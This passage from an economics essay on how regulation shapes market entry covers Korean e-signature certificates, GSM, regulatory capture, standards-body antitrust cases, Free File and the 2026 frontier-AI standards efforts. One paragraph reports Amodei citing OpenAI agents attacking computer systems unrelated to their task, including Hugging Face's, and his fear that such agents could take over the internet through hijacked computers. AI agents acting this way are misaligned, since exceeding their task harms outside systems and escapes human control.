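New certificate providers found it harder to enter banking. After the repeal, Asia Economy's *Banking Sector's 'Certificate Push and Pull' Leaves Consumer Choice Expansion* reported that none of the five largest banks had adopted the KakaoPay or Toss certificate, although people had obtained more than 20 million of them. The banks mainly used their own certificates and one they had developed with KFTC. Song's *KFTC Becomes First Certified Authority to Obtain Recognition* reports that KFTC was also the first of the old authorities to win recognition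 under the voluntary scheme that replaced accreditation. An academic article on the limits of the reform, *개정 전자서명법의 한계와 법제도 개선방안*, identifies further barriers, including rules for verifying customers' real names and separate certificate systems in different sectors.

### The mobile standard that Europe reserved

Europe's mobile phone standard began with a similar choice and turned out much better. In the 1980s most European countries had their own analogue networks, and a phone bought in Sweden did not work in Britain or Germany. In 1982 engineers from the national telephone administrations began designing a common digital system, GSM. A European Community directive in 1987 required member states to reserve part of the 900 MHz band for GSM by 1991 and to plan for it to use the rest later. Operators from 13 countries also signed an agreement that year to build the networks. The first commercial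 network opened in Finland in 1991.

Reserving the spectrum gave manufacturers a large and predictable market. If a handset costs €100 million to design, its maker must recover €100 from each buyer if it sells a million, but only €10 if it sells ten million. Operators could buy equipment from several suppliers because the standard specified how the parts of a network connected. Customers could switch networks by changing the SIM card in their phone, unless the operator had locked the phone. Standardization thus reduced one of the switching costs that protect incumbents.

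The best statistical evidence concerns the analogue generation. Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven (2001) studied countries around the world and found that mobile phones spread more slowly in those with competing analogue systems than in those with a single one. For digital phones, people usually compare Europe with the United States. The Federal Communications Commission had required one analogue standard but let operators choose their digital technology, and they chose several. At the end of 2000, roughly 39 in 100 Americans had a mobile subscription, compared with more than 70 in 100 people in Britain, Italy and Finland.

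The standard does not account for the whole gap. American customers usually paid to receive calls, which discouraged them from giving out their numbers, and they often had free local calls from home. Many Europeans had prepaid cards, and some had more than one. Competition also required governments to license new operators, which most European countries did in the 1990s.

Handset makers also competed on unequal terms. Rudi Bekkers, Geert Duysters and Bart Verspagen (2002) found that a few companies that held essential patents and licensed them to one another came to dominate the supply of GSM equipment. Anyone could read the specification, but a newcomer without patents to trade had to pay to use it.

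The American approach gave a new technology a chance. Qualcomm, a company founded in 1985, persuaded several operators to adopt CDMA, which lets many calls share the same frequencies by giving each its own code. European operators could not use CDMA in the band reserved for GSM. The third generation of mobile networks, including Europe's own UMTS standard, then used a form of CDMA. If every country had reserved its spectrum for GSM, Qualcomm would have found it much harder to prove that its system worked.

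Europe's rule became a problem after operators launched UMTS in the early 2000s, because the directive still reserved the 900 MHz band for GSM. Operators built UMTS at about 2,100 MHz, where signals do not travel as far. If a mast's signal reaches 1.5 times as far at 900 MHz, the mast covers 2.25 times the area, so a rural network needs fewer than half as many masts. The European Commission proposed opening the 900 MHz band in 2007, and the EU amended the directive in September 2009.

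The amendment did not clearly help entrants. The oldest operators held most of the 900 MHz licences. In Britain only Vodafone and O2 had them, while the newest network, 3, had to build at higher frequencies. As long as the directive kept UMTS out of the band, Vodafone and O2 had to build their UMTS networks at higher frequencies too. Opening it gave them a cheaper way to cover the countryside, so the EU told governments to check whether the existing allocation would distort competition. As with voting machines, revising the rules could favour incumbents, here because of assets they had acquired under the old rule.

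Several differences help explain why GSM served Europe better than certificates served Korea. Phones have to connect with each other, so a shared standard is valuable in itself, whereas different banks can accept different kinds of signature. GSM equipment also came from competing suppliers in many countries. The directive called for a common specification without fixing its details, so the standards body could add mobile data in the 1990s without a change in the law, which became necessary only when a wholly different radio system arrived.

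### Rules that set an outcome

Kim and colleagues conclude that regulators should "decree the outcome" and leave the mechanism to banks. The outcome they propose is that customers do not lose money through fraud. Suppose fraud would cost €5 per customer a year without any protection. An old method costs €2 and prevents 60 per cent of it, while a new one costs €3 and prevents 90 per cent. A bank that must refund its customers pays €4 with the old method (€2 for the method and €2 in refunds) and €3.50 with the new one (€3 and €0.50), so it switches. If the law instead prescribes the old method and leaves losses with the customer, the bank pays €2 and has no reason to ask for a change. A rule that sets only the outcome can stay the same for decades without holding back new technology.

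Rules that set a required result are harder to enforce. An inspector can quickly see whether a bank uses SEED, but needs reliable data to know how much its customers lose to fraud. In 2011 only four European countries published full figures for bank fraud. Some failures also take years to appear. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code, which required walls to keep water out but let builders choose how. Many new houses later leaked and rotted, about 42,000 of them according to a 2009 estimate for the government.

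Judging firms by results can itself favour large ones. If the limit is one fraud case a year per 1,000 customers, a start-up with 2,000 customers may have two. If its true risk is twice the limit, it will still pass in about one year out of four. If its true risk is half the limit, it will fail in about one year out of twelve despite being safe. A bank with two million customers has so many cases that chance hardly affects its result. The regulator may sensibly trust the large bank's record and ask the start-up for other evidence, which costs money to produce.

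Broad duties, like those in the GDPR, also favour firms that can afford lawyers to interpret them. A law can reduce this disadvantage by combining broad duties with specific technical rules. Under the EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures, a signature that met detailed technical conditions had the same standing as a handwritten one. Courts could not reject other signatures merely because they failed to meet those conditions. A start-up could meet the conditions for legal certainty, or use its own method and be ready to show that it was reliable. A start-up that uses its own method still needs customers willing to accept the risk, and Korea's largest banks were slow to do so even after the law allowed it.

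## How established firms shape rules and keep them in place

South Korea kept its official certificates for about 20 years after the original reason for them had disappeared. Habit explains part of the delay. Politics can also prolong such delays, because a rule that protects some firms gives them both the money and the motive to defend it.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

George Stigler set out the basic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry acquires from politicians in exchange for votes and money. An industry may want the state to grant subsidies, control the entry of rivals, act against substitute products, and fix prices. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, because new firms would otherwise share its other gains.

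Suppose a rule that keeps out new firms costs 50 million customers €2 each a year, or €100 million in all, and brings four incumbents €20 million each. The customers lose €20 million more than the firms gain. But an hour spent writing to a politician is worth more to a customer than the €2 at stake, while each firm can justify spending millions on lobbying. The four firms can also agree on how to share that cost, whereas nearly all of the 50 million customers will leave the work to somebody else. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this problem in 1965.

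The firms the rule keeps out are also weak opponents, and many do not exist yet. In the entry model, the exemption was worth 300 a year to each of the four incumbents. The five excluded firms would have made no profit once all of them had entered, so they had little reason to pay for a campaign against the exemption.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers, many of whom owned trucks, wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where more farms had trucks, and in states where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This pattern is consistent with a contest between organized interests, though the test largely leaves out the general public.

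Deregulation is harder for the theory to explain. Trucking companies and the truck drivers' union fought the 1980 law that opened American trucking to new firms, and lost, although they were the sort of groups Stigler expected to win. Permits that companies had bought from one another for large sums became almost worthless. Sam Peltzman, who had turned Stigler's argument into a formal theory, argued in 1989 that some protected industries had little left to defend by the time they were deregulated. Airlines that could not cut fares had competed by adding flights, which used up much of the profit. If he is right, a rule's defenders can grow weaker over time as well as stronger. This explanation fits trucking less well, because its permits were still valuable when the law passed.

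### Protection that pays for itself

Stigler described a single bargain. In *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022), Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya modelled what happens when the bargain repeats. In their model, protection raises a firm's profits, and the firm spends those profits on political influence to secure more protection.

For example, an incumbent might earn €10 million a year in open competition and €16 million with protection, so it would pay up to €6 million a year to keep that protection. Over five years it collects an extra €30 million, part of which it can spend on influencing the next political decision, while an excluded rival has earned nothing in this market. The incumbent can also use the money to grow, which makes further protection worth more to it.

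In the model, this loop has a limit. Once a firm becomes too dominant, its interests diverge from the politician's, because it has little to fear from rivals and so less reason to pay for help against them. Callander and his colleagues show that this split can make the market even less efficient instead of helping customers. Their model explains how the loop could work but provides little evidence of how common it is.

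More competition can worsen regulators' decisions, according to theoretical work on the regulation of innovative industries. Regulators usually know less about a new technology than the firms that build it, and competition could weaken each firm's incentive to inform them. Suppose a €10 million study would prove that a planned rule is mistaken, and that avoiding the mistake is worth €12 million to the industry. A monopolist would pay for the study. Four equal competitors would gain only €3 million each, so none would pay for it alone, and the regulator would adopt the bad rule. The four could share the cost, but that requires rivals to cooperate.

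People can keep defending a rule after it has stopped earning anyone above-normal profits. Gordon Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. If a taxi licence brings in an extra €10,000 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a buyer will pay about €200,000 for it. The first holder takes the gain by selling. The next owner earns only a normal return on the €200,000, but would lose all of that money if the city let anyone drive a taxi. In New York, licences sold for more than $1 million in the years before Uber and similar companies took much of the trade under a different type of licence, and many recent buyers had borrowed heavily.

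Tullock's argument directly supports the claim that rules stay in place, because the longer a rule lasts, the more owners have paid full price for their licences. The argument applies best to licences that people can sell. It applies less well to a data protection department, which a company cannot sell, though the company may still resent a change that makes the department useless.

### Votes and letters inside standards bodies

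Incumbents can defend a rule outside legislatures too, in the private associations that write many technical standards. Governments then adopt these standards as law. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities copy with few changes.

Around 1980, nearly all electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building, was steel. A maker of plastic conduit proposed that the next edition of the code permit its product, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed votes from a majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

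The largest steel-conduit maker, Allied Tube, met with other steel companies and agreed to pack that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, including sales agents and one executive's wife, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. Organizers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

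The plastic-conduit maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied Tube argued it was only trying to influence legislation, which American antitrust law generally permits even when the aim is to harm a competitor. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because the company had manipulated a private association whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. The steel makers would probably have been safe if they had lobbied a state legislature for the same result. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp in The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2026), plastic conduit spread quickly after the association reversed its decision.

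A scheduled review helps an entrant only if the entrant has a fair chance of winning it. The electrical code was adaptive regulation by any ordinary definition, since the association published a new edition every three years, but the incumbents used the revision process to keep the old rule.

The other well-known case concerned a standards body's interpretation of its own code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that nearly every US state had adopted. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that cut off the fuel after a short delay.

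An executive of McDonnell & Miller sat on the society's boiler subcommittee. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. The society forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply that cast doubt on such devices. The text of the code had not changed, but McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated it.

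In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, partly to give standards bodies a reason to supervise their volunteers. The ruling came 11 years after the letter, and by then Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. Antitrust damages can deter other incumbents, but they come too late to help a start-up with 15 months of funding.

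### The Free File agreement

A bargain between an industry and a government can also last for decades in a digital market. In 2002 the US government wanted more people to file their tax returns online, and one option was for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to build its own free website. The tax-software industry proposed instead that a group of companies would give free software to at least 60 per cent of taxpayers, and the IRS would promise not to build a competing service. The two sides signed the Free File agreement that October. In 2005 they changed the target to the 70 per cent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes.

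About five million people used Free File in 2005. In the 2019 filing season only 2.5 million did, or 2.4 per cent of the 104 million who were eligible. The Treasury's inspector general for tax estimated that more than 14 million eligible people may have paid for software they could have had for free. The IRS had done little to advertise the programme, and some companies steered people away from it. In 2019 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block had added code to their Free File pages that kept the pages out of search results.

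At the end of that year the IRS banned the practice and removed its promise not to compete. H&R Block left the programme in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. The IRS opened its own service, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024 and expanded it to 25 the next year, when nearly 300,000 people filed with it. The Trump administration closed it before the 2026 season. Free File continues under an agreement that runs until 2029.

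The IRS's promise not to offer its own tax-filing website lasted 17 years. Building one would have been risky in 2002 but fairly ordinary by 2019. The agreement kept out the government rather than private entrants, and several smaller software companies gained customers through the IRS's Free File page. The case shows how a voluntary programme can protect an industry from a public competitor, but it is much weaker evidence that the programme kept start-ups out.

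### Frontier AI in 2026

In autumn 2026, the companies that build the most powerful AI models began to design common rules for themselves. Some had first wanted the government involved. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the strongest systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

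The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that each leading company first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei notes that parts of the second step are "legally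 challenging" and need government support.

Antitrust law is the legal obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much they will produce. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Altman also suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

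Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three had already been cooperating for several weeks. On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calling for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and American leadership of international standards. Altman repeated the call for standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September and said OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

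The next day, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch their body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight. It is modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA is an imperfect model, since it works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

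On 29 September, Donald Trump and six executives from a different group of companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg thought of the accord after a conversation at a state dinner. He also circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both men had opposed the executive order, to which the accord was a voluntary alternative.

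Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no new legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves room for a later law by suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

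The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

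### Who is inside and who is outside

| Arrangement | Inside | Outside | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to match it | Other developers | Companies' own promises |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta and many open-weight developers, at first | Planned |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Microsoft and Amazon, which attended but did not sign, and smaller developers | Voluntary |
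| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI models | Developers of less advanced models | Bill in Congress |

None of these arrangements legally binds smaller companies or open-weight developers, who publish their models for others to run on their own computers. But the standards body intends to define which models need evaluation, and 李 reports that outsiders' models could fall under its standards once they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who may have no part in writing the standards.

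The history of the electrical code suggests how a private standard could come to bind outsiders. Customers or insurers might demand compliance, or a legislature might copy the standard into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills before Congress, all of which would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That bill and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to verify the models. If Congress accepted auditors certified by the new standards body, three incumbents would have helped decide who may approve their competitors' products.

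The accord's controls include monitoring a model during deployment. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, because it cannot see or recall the copies. A law requiring continuous monitoring would therefore rule out open-weight models even if it applied equally to every developer, much as requiring lawyers at house sales shuts out lay providers.

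The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it depends less on standards the industry writes for itself. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

### A safety agreement or a cartel?

The companies have serious safety reasons for wanting to cooperate. In his essay, Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also cites an attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on computer systems unrelated to their task, including the software platform Hugging Face's. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

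A company that slows down alone may lose customers. Suppose two labs each earn 4 if both race and 6 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 1 and the other earns 8. Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 unless they can make an agreement that holds. Amodei's proposal makes sense in this situation, and the essay says coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

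An ordinary cartel has the same structure, with price-cutting in place of "racing". The labs' profits alone do not show whether the extra 2 comes from fewer accidents or from customers who pay more for slower progress. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it proposed slowing it down. That is a reason for suspicion, though Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run competing labs, also supported the proposal.

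A pace limit's effect on entrants would depend largely on which models it covers. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a test and an entrant's model scores 70. If no company may improve by more than 10 points a year, the entrant can never catch a leader that improves as fast as the rule allows. If the limit applies only to models that score 100 or more, an entrant that gains 30 points in a year while the leader gains 10 cuts the gap from 30 to 10. A limit on frontier models alone could therefore help entrants, but the companies that want the limit would also help define the frontier.

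In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes AI companies' requests for a federal agency to license large models, a ban on separate state rules, and protection from antitrust law. She thinks all three would free the companies from laws that already work. She argues that the prospect of lawsuits deters companies from building dangerous products and investors from funding them, and that companies can share safety information without colluding. In her view, state prosecutors and private lawsuits also provide protection if the industry captures the federal regulator.

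Teachout also argues that companies can control a new regulatory regime more easily than an old one, which conflicts with the claim that static rules favour incumbents. General rules on negligence and collusion long predate AI companies, so no AI company helped write them. These rules may still protect poorly against a catastrophe, because a company can pay damages only up to what it owns. If an accident caused €500 billion of harm and the company was worth €50 billion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

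Free-market critics share Teachout's suspicion of a licensing agency but disagree with her about much else. Abbott's warning about a moat around Big Tech also covered licensing. Frazier and other critics of regulation see the patchwork of state laws as a burden on small firms, whereas Teachout sees the states as a safeguard against a captured federal agency.

Hovenkamp takes a position between the companies and Teachout. He argues that legislation is too slow and too political to set technical standards for AI, but that rival companies "cannot be trusted" to choose the right amount of innovation because they would choose the most profitable amount. He prefers a properly run standards body. The United States has about 600 private standards bodies, and courts usually accept their decisions if the standards are reasonable and the process is fair. In one case, a court upheld a sanitation body's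 construction standards for commercial refrigerators because the rejected manufacturer could not show discrimination or a plainly anticompetitive purpose.

Hovenkamp's distinction narrows the dispute. Rivals can probably agree on tests, report incidents to each other and certify auditors under existing law, provided that they treat outsiders fairly. They would need an antitrust exemption mainly to agree on a slower pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes ways to hold safety talks without one. Still, if Amodei is right that common standards will not keep development slow enough, someone has to set a limit. If a public agency set it, firms would not need an exemption, but they would have a reason to try to influence the agency.

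The standards body's procedural rules could also determine whether it becomes a barrier. The maker of plastic conduit could at least propose a change and put it to a vote, which it lost by four votes. The three AI companies have not decided who may join their body, so it is unclear whether a developer like Cohere could do even that.

### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets out a test for claims of capture. A researcher should first say what policy would serve the public interest, in terms specific enough for others to dispute. The researcher must then show that the industry intended to change the policy and acted to do so, and that the policy moved away from the public interest as a result. Critics often infer capture merely because a company took part in writing a rule or gained from it.

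The conduit vote is one of the few cases with evidence clear enough to come close to meeting this standard, even though the association was a private body. The association's expert panel had approved plastic conduit, which is a reasonable indication of the public interest. The use of recruits and walkie-talkies shows intent and action, and the four-vote margin shows that these efforts changed the result.

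In the 2004 article *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter showed that a regulator with no bias towards industry may still favour established companies, which can look like capture. Suppose a regulator needs 6 months of tests to be confident about an established firm, because it has seen the firm's earlier products, but 12 months to be equally confident about a new firm. Its approvals would favour the established firm even if nobody had lobbied. To distinguish this from capture, one could check whether the gap disappears once the new firm has built up a record.

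The AI accord meets only part of the test. Zuckerberg's role is good evidence that the industry acted. If 李's account is correct, the industry's opposition also moved policy away from a federal regulator and towards voluntary promises. But whether that harmed the public depends on how well the regulator would have done its job, and people who fear licensing would say the country is better off without it.

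Even if the accord is a case of capture, it does not protect incumbents from entrants, because it imposes nothing on entrants. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep rivals out. The planned standards body raises the opposite worry, that incumbents will use it to keep rivals out, but nobody can test this until the body has made decisions. Useful evidence would include its members' votes and whether evaluators who did not know who had built a model would reach the same verdicts.

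Large technology companies have often fought regulation, as many did with California's SB 1047. In 2022 Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta opposed a federal bill that would have stopped the biggest platforms from favouring their own products, and it never reached a vote of the full Senate. Stigler's theory can easily explain their opposition, because the bill applied only to the biggest platforms and would have helped their rivals.

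A California ballot measure is harder to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. A state law that took effect in 2020 could have required ride and delivery companies to treat their drivers as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million campaigning for the measure, which let them keep using contractors on certain conditions, and about 59 per cent of voters approved it. It covered any company in the same business, so a start-up that had spent nothing on the campaign could also hire drivers on those terms.

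## How stable rules help new firms

California's ballot measure set the kind of contract that any ride or delivery company, existing or future, could offer drivers. Supporters of stable regulation think new firms gain most from knowing such rules in advance.

### Waiting for the rules to settle

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* explains why an unsettled law can delay a profitable project. Their theory applies when a firm can postpone spending money but cannot recover it once spent.

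Suppose a product costs 100 to develop. It will bring in 150 if the legislature chooses a lenient rule and 70 if it chooses a strict one. The odds are even, and the vote is a year away. A firm that invests now can expect to bring in 110, a gain of 10. A firm that waits will invest only if the rule is lenient, so it has an even chance of gaining 50 next year. At 10 per cent interest, that chance is worth about 23 today. The firm therefore waits, and half the time it never invests.

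If the law is already settled and the product is certain to bring in 105, the firm gains 5 by investing now. Waiting would only delay that gain, so the firm invests, even though 105 is less than the average of 110 under the unsettled law.

With these payoffs, the firm invests at once only if the chance of a lenient rule is above about 87 per cent. If it had to decide today or never, 38 per cent would be enough. A larger payoff under the lenient rule changes little. If that payoff were 250, investing now would gain 60 and waiting about 68, because a firm that waits can still earn the payoff and avoids the loss.

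In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) works through a similar case, a factory whose product may rise or fall in price. The factory is worth $1,100 on average, but its owner should build it at once only if it costs less than $642. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policies may do more for investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates. He admits that the literature is mostly theoretical and calls the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing".

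The theory favours a settled rule only if firms would still develop the product under it. If the legislature permanently adopted the strict rule, nobody would develop the product, whereas under the unsettled law somebody would do so half the time. The delay caused by unsettled law may also be temporary. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) models an expected tax change and finds that firms postpone projects until the policy is settled and then catch up.

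Only firms that survive the wait can catch up. An incumbent can live on its existing products, but a start-up has to keep paying its staff. If that costs 15 for the year, waiting is worth only about 8, and the start-up is better off investing immediately and accepting an even chance of losing 30. Its investors can still wait by putting their money into something else. Whether uncertainty hurts entrants more than incumbents therefore depends partly on whether start-ups can find investors willing to take that risk.

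Some participants in *Stuck in translation*, a study of views within the digital health industry, argued that pharmaceutical companies' caution left a larger share of innovation to start-ups. Where no rule clearly applied, many innovators launched products without contacting regulators first. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that unclear rules can favour newcomers who take risks that established companies will not, some of which may fall on patients.

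### Promises to investors

Investors may also fear that a government will change the terms after they have spent their money. A telephone network might cost €100 million to build and €5 million a year to run. The government might promise prices that will bring in €20 million a year, then cut them once the network is built, so that revenue falls to €6 million. The company would keep the network running, since it would still earn €1 million a year more than it would by closing, but it would never recover its €100 million. An investor who foresees this will not build the network, even though both sides would have gained from the original bargain.

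Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, examined this problem in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures could work well as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) report in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* that telecommunications investment jumped in Britain even though its constitution gave investors little protection. British Telecom's licence was one safeguard, because the regulator could change it only by a known procedure that required either the company's consent or a review by the competition authority.

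A government's promise to early investors can keep later firms out of the market. In 1988 Jamaica gave its telephone company exclusive licences for 25 years. The government later negotiated an early end to the monopoly. Digicel, a new mobile company, entered in 2001 and soon overtook the incumbent in mobile service. Britain promised in 1983 not to license a third long-distance network for seven years. Such promises encouraged investment in networks by protecting investors from competition. The commitment argument therefore supports entrants only when the promise covers them too.

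### What each change costs

Every change in the rules adds another fixed compliance cost, so frequent changes burden small firms most. If each revision costs a firm €500,000 in legal advice and redesign, five revisions in a decade cost €2.5 million, however little the firm sells.

Letting officials change rules at their discretion also favors firms that have access to those officials. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A start-up with no contacts in Washington could hardly count on negotiating such a quick settlement, but it can read a statute without them.

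On the other hand, a change that removes a burden can help small firms far more than it hurts them, and fixed rules would deny them that benefit. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers found that after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deregulated some kinds of medical device, more firms entered, and the quantity and quality of new technologies rose, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. Severe adverse events did not increase.

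### The first medical device of its kind

Medical devices also provide some of the best evidence that clear rules speed up entry. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the FDA took 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer to approve the first device of a given kind than later ones, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. By a rough estimate, such a delay accounts for at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. A start-up that spends $200,000 a month would need another $1.4 million to survive the delay.

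Technological novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. Uncertainty about what an application should contain seems to have mattered more, because approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. Stern suggests that regulators could reduce such uncertainty by issuing guidance promptly and communicating better, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

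Small firms were less likely to produce the first device of its kind. This fits the idea that delay deters firms with little money, though small firms may also do less of the research that leads to new kinds of device. The regulator learns from the first application, so a small firm can save time by letting a large one go first, but it gives up any profit from being alone in the market.

Europe's approval process has also become slow. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that the median time from application to certificate is about 19 to 22 months for medical devices and 17 to 19 months for diagnostic tests such as blood tests. Preliminary review and issuing the certificate took up a substantial share of that time, although neither involves technical assessment. The figures come from a voluntary industry survey. Independent figures should follow from January 2028,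 when the bodies that issue the certificates have to publish their own times.

### Cloud investment after the Cablevision ruling

In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a digital video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement. A district court ruled in their favour in March 2007, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision in August 2008.

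The ruling mattered to cloud computing companies, which also keep copies of their customers' files. Their investors had reason to worry about copyright, because record companies had sued the backers of the music-sharing service Napster. Those backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of at least $100 million.

In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), Lerner and Rafert compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. They estimate that the ruling, together with less favourable ones in France and Germany, led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years.

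Several checks suggest the effect is real. Investment rose significantly in companies that rent out storage and computing power, but not in those that sell ready-made software, which were less exposed to copyright suits. The effect was stronger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses also rose by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent more than expected over two days.

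The size of the effect is less certain. Average American investment rose from $131.0 million to $184.7 million a quarter, or by $537 million over ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate of the effect is larger than that rise, which implies that investment would have fallen without the ruling. A fall is plausible, since the financial crisis became acute a month later, but the estimate then depends heavily on the comparison with Europe. European cloud companies had attracted only $7.0 million a quarter before the ruling, less than half the size of an average late-stage funding round. Lerner and Rafert did find a significant effect when they counted funding rounds instead of dollars.

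The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade association, partly funded the study and also funded Lerner's earlier version. Its members included Google and Microsoft, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Both companies sold cloud services and stood to gain from the ruling.

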